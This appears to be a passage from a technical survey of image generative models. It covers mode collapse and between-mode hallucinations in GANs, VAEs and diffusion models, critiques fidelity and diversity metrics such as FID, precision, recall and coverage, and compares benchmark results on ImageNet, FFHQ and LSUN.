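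The same thing can happen to the features of an image. Aithal and colleagues made 5,000 small images with three columns, one for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon. Each shape appeared with probability one half. No training image had two shapes of the same kind, but about 5% of the generated images did. Inside the network, the representations of images with two squares lay between those of images with a single square near the top and those of images with a single square near the bottom, although the images themselves were not blurred averages of pixels. A model trained on photographs of hands also produced some with extra or missing fingers. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since there is no exact score for hands to substitute for the learned one.

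In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by making the score smoother. They penalised large network weights or used less training data, and both changes produced more samples between modes. Either change could also have harmed the model in other ways, so they also needed to test a steeper score. Adding a training term that favours one reduced stray samples from 1.18% to 1.08% on the 25-Gaussian grid, and impossible images from 29.5% to 3.0% on a shapes dataset. Malformed hands fell from 11% to 5%, but another experiment in the same paper gives 23% for the unmodified model, so the figures for hands are rough. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) also proposes sharpening the score between modes, using its second derivative to find the uncertain regions.

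Detecting the bad samples has proved harder than first reported. Aithal and colleagues noticed that when a sample is between modes, the predicted clean image keeps changing late in sampling. Filtering on this variation removed 95% of the impossible shape images and kept 95% of the valid ones. Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, tried the filter on two shapes datasets and on images of hands. Discarding the most suspicious 10% of images removed 12%, 18% and 9% of the bad ones, not much better than the 10% expected from discarding images at random. They sampled in 25 steps, whereas Aithal and colleagues used 250 for shapes, which may explain part of the difference.

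In their own remedy, Triaridis and colleagues use a classifier at each step to identify the mode closest to the unfinished image, then push the image towards that mode. This removed 74% of the impossible images on one shapes dataset and 45% of the malformed hands. On ImageNet, their best setting raised precision, the share of generated images within the real data's estimated range, from 0.53 to 0.77. But the images became less diverse, with recall falling from 0.61 to 0.52 and some classes becoming too common.

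### All three families on the same data

An informal experiment by kvfrans, in an online essay, compares GANs, VAEs and diffusion models on data whose modes are not equally common. The dataset uses six fixed digit images: two different zeros and one each of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The 3 appears half as often as each zero, the 1 or the 2, and the 4 appears a quarter as often, so they make up about 11% and 5% of the data. A third of the digits are green, and the rest are a random mixture of red and blue. The models use small networks that are as similar as possible.

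The VAE reproduced the digits' frequencies surprisingly well, though its images of the rarer digits were less accurate. The GAN collapsed, producing only 2s in one run and only 0s in another. Minibatch discrimination improved its frequencies but made the images worse. The diffusion model produced every digit, with frequencies slightly less accurate than the VAE's. Its main fault was colouring some pixels of a digit red and others blue when the whole digit should have been one shade of purple.

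This matches what theory predicts for each family, but it is weak evidence about their relative quality. The networks were tiny, and each digit was a single fixed image, which suits a VAE because its decoder has no variation in shape to average away. The GAN also collapsed completely, which is worse than most of the results above, and a better-tuned GAN might have done well.

### From countable modes to photographs

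Photographs do not divide into separate modes like these. Pictures of sitting spaniels can shade gradually into pictures of spaniels lying down, so nobody can say how many kinds of spaniel picture there are. Not every blend is a mistake, either. Triaridis and colleagues point out that a hand with a skin tone between those of two training examples is a useful new image, but a hand halfway between two finger positions may have six fingers. Chen (2025) argues in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* that diffusion models can create new images between their training examples because the score is smoothed. If so, a method that removed all smoothing would also remove much of the model's ability to generalise.

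Triaridis and colleagues consider stray samples nearly impossible to define precisely on ImageNet, and Bhosale and colleagues say that detecting them reliably in natural images is still an open problem. The rates measured on Gaussians and shapes therefore cannot be checked directly against photographs.

Metz and colleagues tested for missing content in photographs without counting modes. For each of 1,280 CIFAR-10 training images, they searched for the latent code that made each GAN reproduce the image most closely. If a GAN has dropped a kind of image, no code should reproduce it well. They compared GANs trained with 0, 1, 5 and 10 unrolling steps. The GAN with ten steps gave the closest match for 61% of the images, and the one without unrolling for fewer than 1%, even though samples from all four looked equally good.

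## How fidelity and diversity are measured, and how far the measures can be trusted

Since nobody can count the modes of photographs, researchers estimate fidelity and diversity by comparing a set of generated images with a set of real ones. They compare features rather than pixels, because two photographs of the same dog taken a second apart can differ in almost every pixel. Features are the internal activations of a network already trained on another task, and images with similar content should have similar features. For years the standard network was Inception-v3, a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which gives 2,048 features per image.

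### Scores that give a single number

The Inception Score uses the classifier's output directly. Let c(y|x) be the probabilities that Inception assigns to the classes y for a generated image x, and c(y) the average of these probabilities over all the generated images:

IS = exp(average of KL(c(y|x)‖c(y)) over the generated images)

The score is high when the classifier assigns each image to one class with high confidence and the images cover many classes. Its maximum is the number of classes. The calculation uses no real images and ignores variety within a class. A program that always returned the same clear picture for each ImageNet class could therefore score close to 1,000. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only about 331 for real ImageNet photographs.

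FID does use real images. It fits one Gaussian to their features, with mean μr and covariance Σr, and another to the features of the generated images, with mean μg and covariance Σg. The score is the Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians:

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

For a single feature, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged do not affect it. In the earlier example with modes at −3 and 3, the wide model N(0, 10) has a distance of exactly 0, even though many of its samples fall between the modes. The one-mode model N(3, 1) has a distance of 13.7.

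FID also depends on the number of images, because small samples give inaccurate covariances. Vashist and colleagues scored random subsets of ImageNet's training photographs against the full set and got FIDs of 4.13 with 10,000 photographs, 1.37 with 30,000 and 0.85 with 50,000. These results are better evidence against comparing FIDs from different sample sizes than for their interpretation, that a model can have a low FID and still cover the data poorly. A random subset of real photographs covers the data about as well as any set of its size could.

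How closely FID tracks fidelity or diversity also depends on the dataset. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that FID tracks fidelity more closely on face datasets and diversity more closely on varied ones such as ImageNet.

Very low FIDs are hard to interpret. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used FID as a training loss to lower a one-step generator's FID to 0.72. Real validation photographs score 1.68 against the same training set. People can still easily tell leading generators' images from photographs, so an FID below 1.68 does not mean that a generator's images are more realistic than real ones.

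A model's FID also depends on the random seed used in training. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same diffusion model 25 times with different seeds. The average FID of a run ranged from 33.75 to 35.42. Retraining changed FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from one trained model, yet published error bars usually reflect only the variation from sampling. Across model sizes and training lengths, the standard deviation between runs was typically about 1.3% of the FID. For a single model with an FID of 15, that gives a 95% interval of ±0.38, which is wider than many of the improvements papers report.

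### Scores that separate fidelity from diversity

The most common scores that measure fidelity and diversity separately place a ball around every image in feature space. The ball's radius is the distance to the image's k-th nearest neighbour in its own set, with k usually 3 or 5. Together, the balls in a set give a rough estimate of where images of that kind lie.

| Score | Measures | Balls around | Definition |
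|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Fidelity | Real images | Share of generated images inside at least one ball |
| Density | Fidelity | Real images | Average number of balls that contain a generated image, divided by k |
| Recall | Diversity | Generated images | Share of real images inside at least one ball |
| Coverage | Diversity | Real images | Share of balls that contain at least one generated image |

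The ball around an isolated image is huge and mostly empty. Naeem and colleagues proposed density and coverage to reduce the effect of such outliers. One huge ball adds at most 1/k to a sample's density, and coverage uses balls built only from real images, so a stray generated image cannot enlarge them. But density averages over samples, so a sample inside many balls can offset a bad one inside none. Density can also exceed 1.

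Even a perfect generator may score below 1 on coverage. If the real and generated sets are equally large and come from the same distribution, each of a real image's k nearest neighbours is equally likely to be real or generated. The image is not covered if all k are real, which happens with probability 1/2^k. The expected coverage is therefore 1 − 1/2^k, or 0.50 for k = 1, 0.88 for k = 3 and 0.97 for k = 5.

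The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2022, measures variety within a single set. To calculate it, one fills an n × n table with the similarity of every pair of images, from 0 to 1, and divides by n. With λ for the eigenvalues of this table, the score is

Vendi = exp(−sum of λ log λ)

The result is an effective number of different images. It is 1 if all the images are identical and n if they have nothing in common. Like the Inception Score, it does not use real data, so images that are varied but unrealistic can score highly.

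### A worked example

Coverage can be perfect even when a generator produces the modes in the wrong proportions. For example, a generator might produce 0.5 three times and 10.5 once when the real data points are 0, 1, 10 and 11. The real data have two equally common modes, but three quarters of the generated samples belong to the left-hand one. With k = 1, the ball around each real point has a radius of 1, the distance to its nearest real neighbour. Each ball contains at least one generated sample, so coverage is 1.0.

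The recall of 0.75 looks like a sensible penalty only by accident. The three samples at 0.5 coincide, so their balls have a radius of zero and contain no real points. The sample at 10.5 is 10 away from its nearest neighbour, so its ball stretches from 0.5 to 20.5 and contains the real points at 1, 10 and 11. Recall counts the real point at 1 as covered because of a sample 9.5 away, and the one at 0 as missing although three samples are only 0.5 away.

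A method from *CADMA* (2026) replaces this test with one-to-one matching. It pairs real points with samples inside their balls, using each point and each sample at most once, and makes as many pairs as possible. Here two of the samples at 0.5 pair with 0 and 1, and the sample at 10.5 pairs with either 10 or 11. That makes three pairs:

effective coverage = pairs / real points = 3/4 = 0.75

mode dropping = coverage − effective coverage = 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25

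mode collapse = (samples inside any real ball − pairs) / real points = (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25

The next table adds two generators, one that is balanced and one that produces only the value 0.5. For the Vendi score, points up to 1 apart count as identical and points further apart count as completely different, so the real data has a score of 2.

| Score | 0.5 three times, 10.5 once | 0.5 twice, 10.5 twice | 0.5 four times |
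|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 6.7 | 0.0 | 50.3 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Density | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Effective coverage | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mode dropping | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Mode collapse | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Vendi | 1.75 | 2 | 1 |

Recall is lower for the balanced generator than for the lopsided one. The repeated samples are not the only reason, because recall would still be zero if the balanced generator produced four different samples (0.4, 0.6, 10.4 and 10.6). The Fréchet distance works well here because the imbalance shifts the mean, but it doesn't identify the kind of error.

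The mode-dropping score in the last column is zero because *CADMA* defines mode dropping narrowly. The score counts only real points that have some samples nearby, but too few. A mode with no samples at all lowers effective coverage instead, so anyone who read only the mode-dropping score would miss modes that were dropped entirely.

### Comparing the scores with human judgement

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared common scores with human judgements of images from 41 models trained on four datasets. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers about whether individual images were real or generated. On three of the datasets, people mistook images from diffusion models for real ones most often. On faces, they did so about as often for diffusion models as for GANs. Yet FID often ranked GANs higher. When computed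 on Inception features, none of the common scores correlated strongly with people's judgements, except on CIFAR-10.

People judged only fidelity, so the diffusion models' poor FID might have reflected a lack of diversity. Stein and colleagues tested this by computing the Vendi score within each ImageNet class. Most of the diffusion models came closer than GigaGAN to the diversity of real photographs despite having a worse FID, so diversity did not explain why FID and human judgments disagreed.

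The main reason FID disagreed with human judgments was Inception, the network it uses to extract features. Heat maps of face photographs showed that the features with the most effect on FID usually lay outside the face. When Stein and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance on features from DINOv2, a network trained without class labels, the results matched human judgments much more closely. This version still favoured fidelity over diversity, and gave a very good score to a strongly guided diffusion model whose images within each class were visibly alike.

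For the same guided model, the overall Vendi score was higher at a guidance scale of γ = 4 than at γ = 1.5 with almost every feature extractor, even though variety within each class had fallen. The overall score mostly reflects how different the classes are from one another, which matters little when the user chooses the class.

### Tests with known answers

People cannot easily judge the diversity of thousands of images, so other audits use data for which the right answer is known. *Position* applied 30 pass-or-fail criteria to six fidelity scores and six diversity scores on artificial data. Density passed 18, the most of any fidelity score. Coverage and a stricter version of recall each passed 13, the most of any diversity score, and ordinary recall passed nine. These totals are a poor guide to choosing a score for images, because some criteria concern tables of numbers, and minor failures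 count as much as serious ones.

Recall passed the basic test when modes vanished one at a time but not when they thinned out together, while coverage passed in both cases. None of the twelve scores responded properly to a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions matched, probably because the matching dimensions dominate the distances. For the same reason, the scores might not detect that a generator gets one feature of every dog wrong.

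*Position* concludes that "no metric is suitable for absolute evaluations". A score may help identify the better of two generators, but it cannot show that either is good. The researchers accept the objection that an imperfect metric can still be useful, but they want users to check that the metric's known failures do not apply to their data.

Recall can even rise when it should fall. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) compared 500 brain scans from a diffusion model with 500 real ones, then removed generated scans in random order. After they had removed 80%, recall had risen from 0.086 to 0.308, while coverage had fallen from 0.384 to 0.152. The remaining scans were further apart, so the balls around them grew and contained more real scans. Recall rose in all twelve layers of the network that supplied the features.

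The experiment shows that recall computed from a small or sparse set can be badly misleading. Nishankar and colleagues call it a test of mode dropping, but removing scans at random thins out all kinds of scan about equally, so it does not show how recall responds when a generator drops particular modes.

The same change can also raise coverage and lower recall. When Dufour and colleagues tuned guidance to give the lowest FID, coverage rose from 0.224 to 0.295 and precision from 0.485 to 0.843, but recall fell from 0.314 to 0.135. This is probably because more samples landed among the real images, which filled more of the balls around those images, and the samples moved closer together, which shrank the balls around the samples. Coverage can therefore rise because fidelity has improved, and a paper could report either a gain or a loss of diversity depending on the score it used.

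In another test, Vashist and colleagues encoded 5,000 photographs with a VAE, added noise to the codes and decoded them. The decoded images were visibly damaged, but precision and recall stayed at 1.00 and coverage at 0.99 or above. Each damaged image had a close neighbour because the real set contained its undamaged original. Most generated images have no such original, so the test probably exaggerates how much damage can occur in practice without lowering precision.

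Copying the training data improves all these scores. When Nishankar and colleagues replaced half of the generated scans with near-copies of real ones, coverage rose from 0.384 to 0.982, and their measure of fidelity also improved. Stein and colleagues tested three scores designed to detect memorisation and found none reliable. They recommend searching the output directly for copies.

### Two repairs

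Coverage counts a real image as covered if the ball around it contains at least one generated sample, so it can fall only slightly when many good samples are lost. Suppose half the output of a perfect generator turned into noise. With k = 5 and equal numbers of real and generated images, the chance that a real image's five nearest neighbours in the combined set are all real would rise from (1/2)⁵ to (2/3)⁵, so coverage would fall only from 0.97 to 0.87.

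Clipped Coverage, from Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, counts how many samples are in each ball:

raw score = average over real images of min(samples in the ball / k, 1)

A real image's ball extends to its k-th real neighbour, so a generator with the right proportions should put about k samples in it. The cap at 1 prevents a surplus in one region from making up for a shortage in another. With k = 1, as in the worked example, the raw score equals ordinary coverage, so the method needs a larger k to detect an imbalance.

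Even with a perfect generator, some balls contain too few generated samples by chance, so the raw score averages only about 0.75 with k = 5 and large sets. Salvy and colleagues correct for this by calculating the raw score expected when a share x of a perfect generator's output is bad, and mapping it to 1 − x. A final score of 0.7 then means that the samples cover the real data as well as a mixture of 70% good samples and 30% bad ones would. Their companion score for fidelity, Clipped Density, caps the contribution of each generated sample and limits the size of the largest balls.

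The other fix, CADMA's one-to-one matching, also limits large balls, by capping every radius at the average. It needs a much larger k than the worked example used (70 by default), because small balls leave many points unmatched by chance.

The CADMA paper compared its method with eight others on data for which the correct coverage was known. One test split real CIFAR-10 photographs into two matching sets and treated one as generated. It then gradually replaced that set's photographs from nine classes with more from the tenth, so the correct score fell linearly from 1 to 0.1. A similar test used a mixture of seven Gaussians. Two further tests replaced good samples with outliers. The table gives the average absolute error.

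| Test | Recall | Coverage | Clipped Coverage | CADMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians, samples moved to one mode | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| Gaussians, outliers added | 0.214 | 0.203 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, samples moved to one class | 0.252 | 0.239 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| CIFAR-10, outliers added | 0.179 | 0.189 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Average | 0.213 | 0.209 | 0.035 | 0.027 |

CADMA's narrow lead over Clipped Coverage means little, because CADMA's developers ran the comparison and also examined the choice of k on CIFAR-10. The large gap between these two scores and the older ones is more convincing, because ordinary coverage should respond too slowly according to the arithmetic above. Both scores still need testing by other groups and on the subtler imbalances of real generators.

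Vashist and colleagues use Chamfer distances instead of balls. They measure fidelity by the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and coverage by the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. Both distances rose steadily as they added noise to the photographs. But in the worked example, both distances are 0.5 for the lopsided generator and for the balanced one, so Chamfer distance can miss errors in the proportions entirely.

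### What the feature extractor leaves out

No score computed from extracted features can reflect information that the extractor has discarded. If an extractor gave two breeds of dog the same features, a generator could replace one breed with the other without changing any such score.

Measures based on Inception features can barely distinguish some recent generators' images from real photographs. With k = 1 and 10,000 images, Vashist and colleagues measured a precision of 0.52 for a one-step generator and 0.51 for real photographs. The generator's coverage was 0.50, exactly the value expected by chance for a perfect generator. Only recall showed a clear difference, at 0.44 for the generator and 0.52 for the photographs.

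Yang and colleagues also found that models trained to match newer features could produce better-looking images than those trained on Inception features, despite having a worse FID. They proposed averaging the Fréchet distance over six feature extractors, after dividing each distance by the one for real validation photographs so that real photographs score 1. The best generator in their tests scored 1.89, still clearly behind real photographs, even though generators had already overtaken real images on FID.

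For specialised images, an extractor trained on similar images is not always more reliable. Nishankar and colleagues tried to tell real brain scans from generated ones by their distance from the average real scan. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, features from a network trained on radiology images scored 0.819, compared with 0.555 for Inception. But they also cite an earlier comparison of sixteen medical image generators, in which extractors trained on ordinary photographs agreed with experts better than extractors trained on medical images did.

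The case for DINOv2 rests largely on agreement with people who judged one image at a time. Such judgements cannot show whether DINOv2's features distinguish the kinds of image that a generator might drop.

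## Benchmark comparisons on natural images

Most comparisons between the families use ImageNet and two narrower sets of photographs, FFHQ (70,000 faces) and LSUN (about 3 million pictures in the bedroom category alone). Researchers usually train the competing models on the same photographs and score them at the same resolution, but they rarely match network size, training compute or year of design. Users can also trade fidelity for diversity, or the reverse, after training, so a model has no single level of either.

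### Truncation in BigGAN and StyleGAN

BigGAN is a GAN that generates an image of a requested ImageNet class. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained it on latent codes from a standard Gaussian but generated their best images with truncation, which redraws any number in the code that is further from zero than a chosen threshold. A threshold of 2 reduces the standard deviation of each number from 1 to 0.88, and a threshold of 0.5 reduces it to 0.28. Codes near the centre of the distribution give cleaner and more typical images.

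For ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, tightening the threshold had this effect:

| Truncation setting | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 142 |
| Lowest FID | 7.7 | 178 |
| Same Inception Score as real validation photographs | 9.3 | 233 |
| Highest Inception Score | 25 | 291 |

Mild truncation improves both FID and the Inception Score. With more truncation, FID gets worse while the Inception Score keeps rising, because the Inception Score doesn't measure variety within a class. BigGAN's Inception Score of 291 means that its images are more uniformly typical of their classes than photographs are, not that they are more realistic.

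Some generators cannot be truncated. A code with only small numbers is an unusual input, and some of Brock and colleagues' larger models produced oversaturated images when given one. Only 16% of the models they trained without a smoothness penalty could be truncated, compared with 60% of those trained with one.

StyleGAN, a face generator from 2019, first converts the latent code into an intermediate vector w. Truncation pulls this vector towards its average:

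truncated w = average w + ψ · (w − average w)

The truncation parameter ψ ranges from 0, where every image comes from the same vector, to 1, where there is no truncation. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) measured precision and recall across this range on FFHQ. Precision was high and recall was zero at ψ = 0. As ψ increased, precision fell and recall rose, but recall was still well below 1 without truncation. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same general decline in precision.

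The curve has a different shape when the scores account for proportions. Salvy and colleagues applied Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage to StyleGAN's bedrooms. As truncation increased from ψ = 1 to ψ = 0.7, both scores rose because common kinds of bedroom that had too few samples nearby now had enough. At ψ = 0.5, fidelity rose further, but coverage fell because many real photographs no longer had any samples nearby. Mild truncation can improve coverage, probably because an untruncated GAN produces some poor images that contribute little to it.

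Recall can also miss a loss of variety. In one test, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced a random share of StyleGAN's vectors with the average vector, so part of the output came from the same point. Precision rose, and recall rose slightly. The method looked much worse when they used FID instead of recall.

Training choices can have a similar effect to truncation. StyleGAN's discriminator has a layer, related to minibatch discrimination, that measures variation across a batch. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues removed it, the balance shifted considerably towards precision. A GAN with low recall may therefore have been tuned for fidelity, and a single pair of precision and recall scores cannot show how much diversity the same design could have reached.

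### Diffusion models overtake GANs

GANs had the best scores on most image benchmarks until 2021. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) suggested that this was because researchers had spent years refining GAN architectures and because GANs could give up diversity for fidelity. They set out to give diffusion models both advantages, and called their improved network ADM, for "ablated diffusion model".

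To trade diversity for fidelity, they introduced classifier guidance, a forerunner of the classifier-free method. They trained a classifier on noised images and used it to shift the mean of each sampling step:

guided mean = predicted mean + s · Σ · ∇ log p(c|x_t)

Here Σ is the variance of the step's noise, and the gradient points towards images to which the classifier assigns a higher probability of class c. If the diffusion model is already conditioned on the class, as in the table below, s = 0 means no guidance and s = 1 corresponds roughly to γ = 2. Reducing the randomness of the sampler, the closest equivalent of truncation, made the images blurry and lowered both precision and recall.

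| Data (256 × 256 pixels) | Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet | VQ-VAE-2 | 31.11 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | ADM, no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet | ADM, s = 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | ADM, s = 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| LSUN bedrooms | StyleGAN | 2.35 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| LSUN bedrooms | ADM | 1.90 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
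| LSUN horses | StyleGAN2 | 3.84 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| LSUN horses | ADM | 2.57 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| LSUN cats | StyleGAN2 | 7.25 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| LSUN cats | ADM | 5.57 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Dhariwal and Nichol computed these scores with the same code and the full training set as the reference, except for VQ-VAE-2, whose scores they took from an earlier paper. The ImageNet results match what theory predicts for each family. BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN, has high precision and very low recall, even at its loosest truncation setting. VQ-VAE-2 has much lower precision and higher recall. ADM without guidance has the best recall in the table but a worse FID than BigGAN-deep, so diffusion needed guidance to move ahead on ImageNet. On the LSUN categories, ADM had higher precision and recall than the GANs even without guidance.

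In the row for s = 10, ADM's precision and recall are almost the same as BigGAN-deep's, so much of the difference between the two models is in where they sit on the trade-off. ADM can also reach combinations of precision and recall that BigGAN-deep cannot. But when Dhariwal and Nichol plotted precision against recall for the whole range of both models at 128 × 128 pixels, guidance gave the better trade-off only up to a certain precision, beyond which BigGAN-deep did better.

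BigGAN-deep's missing variety was also visible in its samples. They had similar visual quality to the guided diffusion model's, but Dhariwal and Nichol noticed several kinds of picture that only the diffusion model produced, including close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos, and a tench (a freshwater fish) without a person holding it. Many photographs of tench show an angler holding the fish, so a model that generates only those has learned the most common composition and dropped the others.

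Extra computing power does not explain the result. The main ImageNet model took the equivalent of 962 days of training on one V100 graphics processor, compared with a rough estimate of 128 to 256 for BigGAN-deep. But a shorter run, with a second diffusion model to enlarge the images, took 126 days and reached an FID of 4.93, with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.52. For LSUN horses and cats, ADM took slightly less computation to train than StyleGAN2. Generating an image took far more computation than with a GAN, since the ImageNet models ran 250 sampling steps and a GAN needs one pass. With 25 steps, the guided model still had a recall of 0.49.

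### Effective coverage on ImageNet

*CADMA* applied its one-to-one matching to publicly released images from eleven ImageNet generators. Each comparison used DINOv2 features of 25,000 real and 25,000 generated images, with 25 of each per class. Effective coverage is the share of real images with a match. Mode dropping measures local shortages of generated images, and mode collapse measures local surpluses.

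| Model | Precision | Effective coverage | Mode dropping | Mode collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN (GAN) | 0.531 | 0.461 | 0.180 | 0.113 |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 0.504 | 0.571 | 0.220 | 0.057 |
| GigaGAN (GAN) | 0.525 | 0.549 | 0.244 | 0.044 |
| ADM, no guidance | 0.512 | 0.492 | 0.308 | 0.027 |
| ADM, guided | 0.589 | 0.674 | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| ADM, guided and enlarged | 0.619 | 0.710 | 0.146 | 0.039 |
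| LDM (latent diffusion) | 0.690 | 0.757 | 0.093 | 0.049 |
| DiT, γ = 1.5 | 0.731 | 0.786 | 0.087 | 0.042 |
| DiT, γ = 4.0 | 0.926 | 0.826 | 0.035 | 0.145 |

The best diffusion models have much higher effective coverage than the GANs, and the GANs' age cannot fully explain the difference. StyleGAN-XL and GigaGAN date from 2022 and 2023, as do the diffusion models LDM and DiT, yet the gap between the two pairs is about 0.2. The paper's averages are 0.71 for diffusion models and 0.53 for GANs, but the six diffusion rows come from only three designs, so fewer separate models support the comparison than the number of rows implies.

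### Where the scores disagree

When Dhariwal and Nichol compared BigGAN with unguided ADM (s = 0) and guided ADM (s = 1) using Inception features, BigGAN had the highest precision. With DINOv2 features, it falls between the two versions of ADM. The drop in BigGAN's precision from 0.87 to 0.53 means little on its own, because precision also fell for the other models and the two tests used different numbers of images. The change in order matters more, because both tests appear to have used the same released BigGAN images. BigGAN also has the lowest Clipped Density on DINOv2 features, at 0.12 against 0.17 for unguided ADM and 0.34 for guided ADM, so its reputation for fidelity depends partly on the use of Inception features.

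ADM without guidance also ranks differently across the tables. Its recall of 0.63 was the best in the 2021 table, but its effective coverage is only 0.492, below both newer GANs. The reason is probably low fidelity. Only 52% of its images fall near any real photograph, a share found by adding its effective coverage to its collapse score. Unguided ADM probably has a broad range, but the other 48% of its images are too far from real photographs in DINOv2 features to be paired with any of them. These images can still raise recall, because scattered samples have large balls around them.

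This also explains how guidance can raise effective coverage and concentration together. Between γ = 1.5 and γ = 4, the share of DiT's images near real photographs rises from 83% to 97%. Of the roughly 14 extra images per 100, only four add a new pair, and the other ten are surplus. The share of real photographs with no generated image nearby also rises slightly, from 12.7% to 13.9%. With stronger guidance, the model represents the common kinds of image better but loses a few of the others, much like a GAN under mild truncation.

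Salvy and colleagues also found that guidance resembles truncation. Before they capped the score at 1, the fidelity of the strongly guided DiT was about 1.6 times that of real photographs. They attribute this to sampling that favours dense regions and avoids sparse ones. Real photographs include odd angles and cluttered scenes, so a generator that avoids such images can score higher than the real data.

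The GANs and diffusion models differ surprisingly little in their mode collapse scores, with medians of 0.057 and 0.041. GigaGAN scores slightly lower than LDM. This is partly because the score counts only images near real ones, so a model can lower its score by producing bad images. Among the images near real photographs, the surplus is 20% for BigGAN, 9% for StyleGAN-XL and 7% for GigaGAN. It is 5% or 6% for every diffusion model except the strongly guided DiT, which has 15%. The GANs are still more concentrated by this measure, though the newer ones only modestly so, and strong guidance has a larger effect than the choice of family.

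### Faces and bedrooms

*CADMA* also scored nine generators on FFHQ and eight on LSUN bedrooms. The table shows some of them.

| Data | Model | Precision | Effective coverage | Mode collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | Efficient-VDVAE (VAE) | 0.448 | 0.417 | 0.223 |
| FFHQ | LDM (diffusion) | 0.430 | 0.606 | 0.067 |
| FFHQ | StyleNAT (GAN) | 0.389 | 0.561 | 0.054 |
| FFHQ | StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 0.328 | 0.481 | 0.068 |
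| LSUN bedrooms | ADM (diffusion) | 0.521 | 0.687 | 0.015 |
| LSUN bedrooms | DDPM (diffusion) | 0.306 | 0.439 | 0.031 |
| LSUN bedrooms | StyleGAN (GAN) | 0.418 | 0.465 | 0.111 |
| LSUN bedrooms | Consistency Model | 0.377 | 0.288 | 0.268 |

Efficient-VDVAE, a deep hierarchical VAE, has the highest precision of the nine face generators and also the highest collapse score, the reverse of what the theory of VAEs suggests. One possible explanation is that averaging leaves out unusual faces and produces smooth, typical ones, which lie close to many real faces in feature space. Sampling from a narrowed distribution of codes would have a similar effect. Dhariwal and Nichol note that most models trained by likelihood, the group that includes VAEs, allow this.

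High precision may also not mean that the faces look realistic. Salvy and colleagues compared their own scores with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. The correlation was above 0.8 on the other datasets but not significant on FFHQ, so DINOv2 features may be a poor guide to how realistic faces look.

Efficient-VDVAE is the only VAE in *CADMA*'s tests, so its scores are weak evidence about VAEs in general. The other VAEs measured on photographs lack its high precision. VQ-VAE-2 had low precision and fairly high recall on ImageNet. NVAE scored 1.59 on ordinary Density on CIFAR-10, but its apparent fidelity came entirely from a few oversized balls around real images. The score fell to 0.00 when Salvy and colleagues limited the size of the balls.

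GANs come much closer to diffusion models on faces than on ImageNet. StyleNAT, a GAN whose generator uses a transformer, is only 0.045 behind LDM in effective coverage and has a slightly lower collapse score. Faces in FFHQ share a similar layout, so there are fewer kinds of image to miss. On bedrooms, StyleGAN from 2019 covers slightly more than DDPM, a diffusion model from 2020. StyleGAN's samples are more concentrated, but more of them fall near real bedrooms. ADM, released a year after DDPM, is far ahead of both. Diffusion models can therefore differ more from each other than an average one differs from a good GAN.

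The Consistency Model, which generates images in very few steps, has almost the same precision as iDDPM, an ordinary diffusion model (0.383). But its effective coverage is only 0.288, compared with 0.530 for iDDPM, and its collapse score is the highest of the eight models. Faster sampling may reduce diversity, although one model on one dataset is not enough evidence that the number of steps is responsible.

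### Size and newer models

Network size remains a confounding factor. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) lists 675 million parameters for DiT and 166 million for StyleGAN-XL. It found the two comparable in quality and concluded that GANs balanced quality and efficiency better. DiT's lead over StyleGAN-XL in effective coverage may therefore come partly from its size. Dhariwal and Nichol's runs with similar training budgets are better evidence that diffusion itself has an advantage, but they used GANs designed between 2018 and 2020. R3GAN's recall on small images suggests that a modern GAN would narrow the gap.

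Most of the models that *CADMA* tested date from 2019 to 2024. The newest, VAR, generates an image as a series of increasingly detailed grids of discrete codes, and is neither a GAN nor a diffusion model. One version reached an effective coverage of 0.800 and a collapse score of 0.036, both slightly better than DiT's at γ = 1.5, so broad coverage does not require diffusion.

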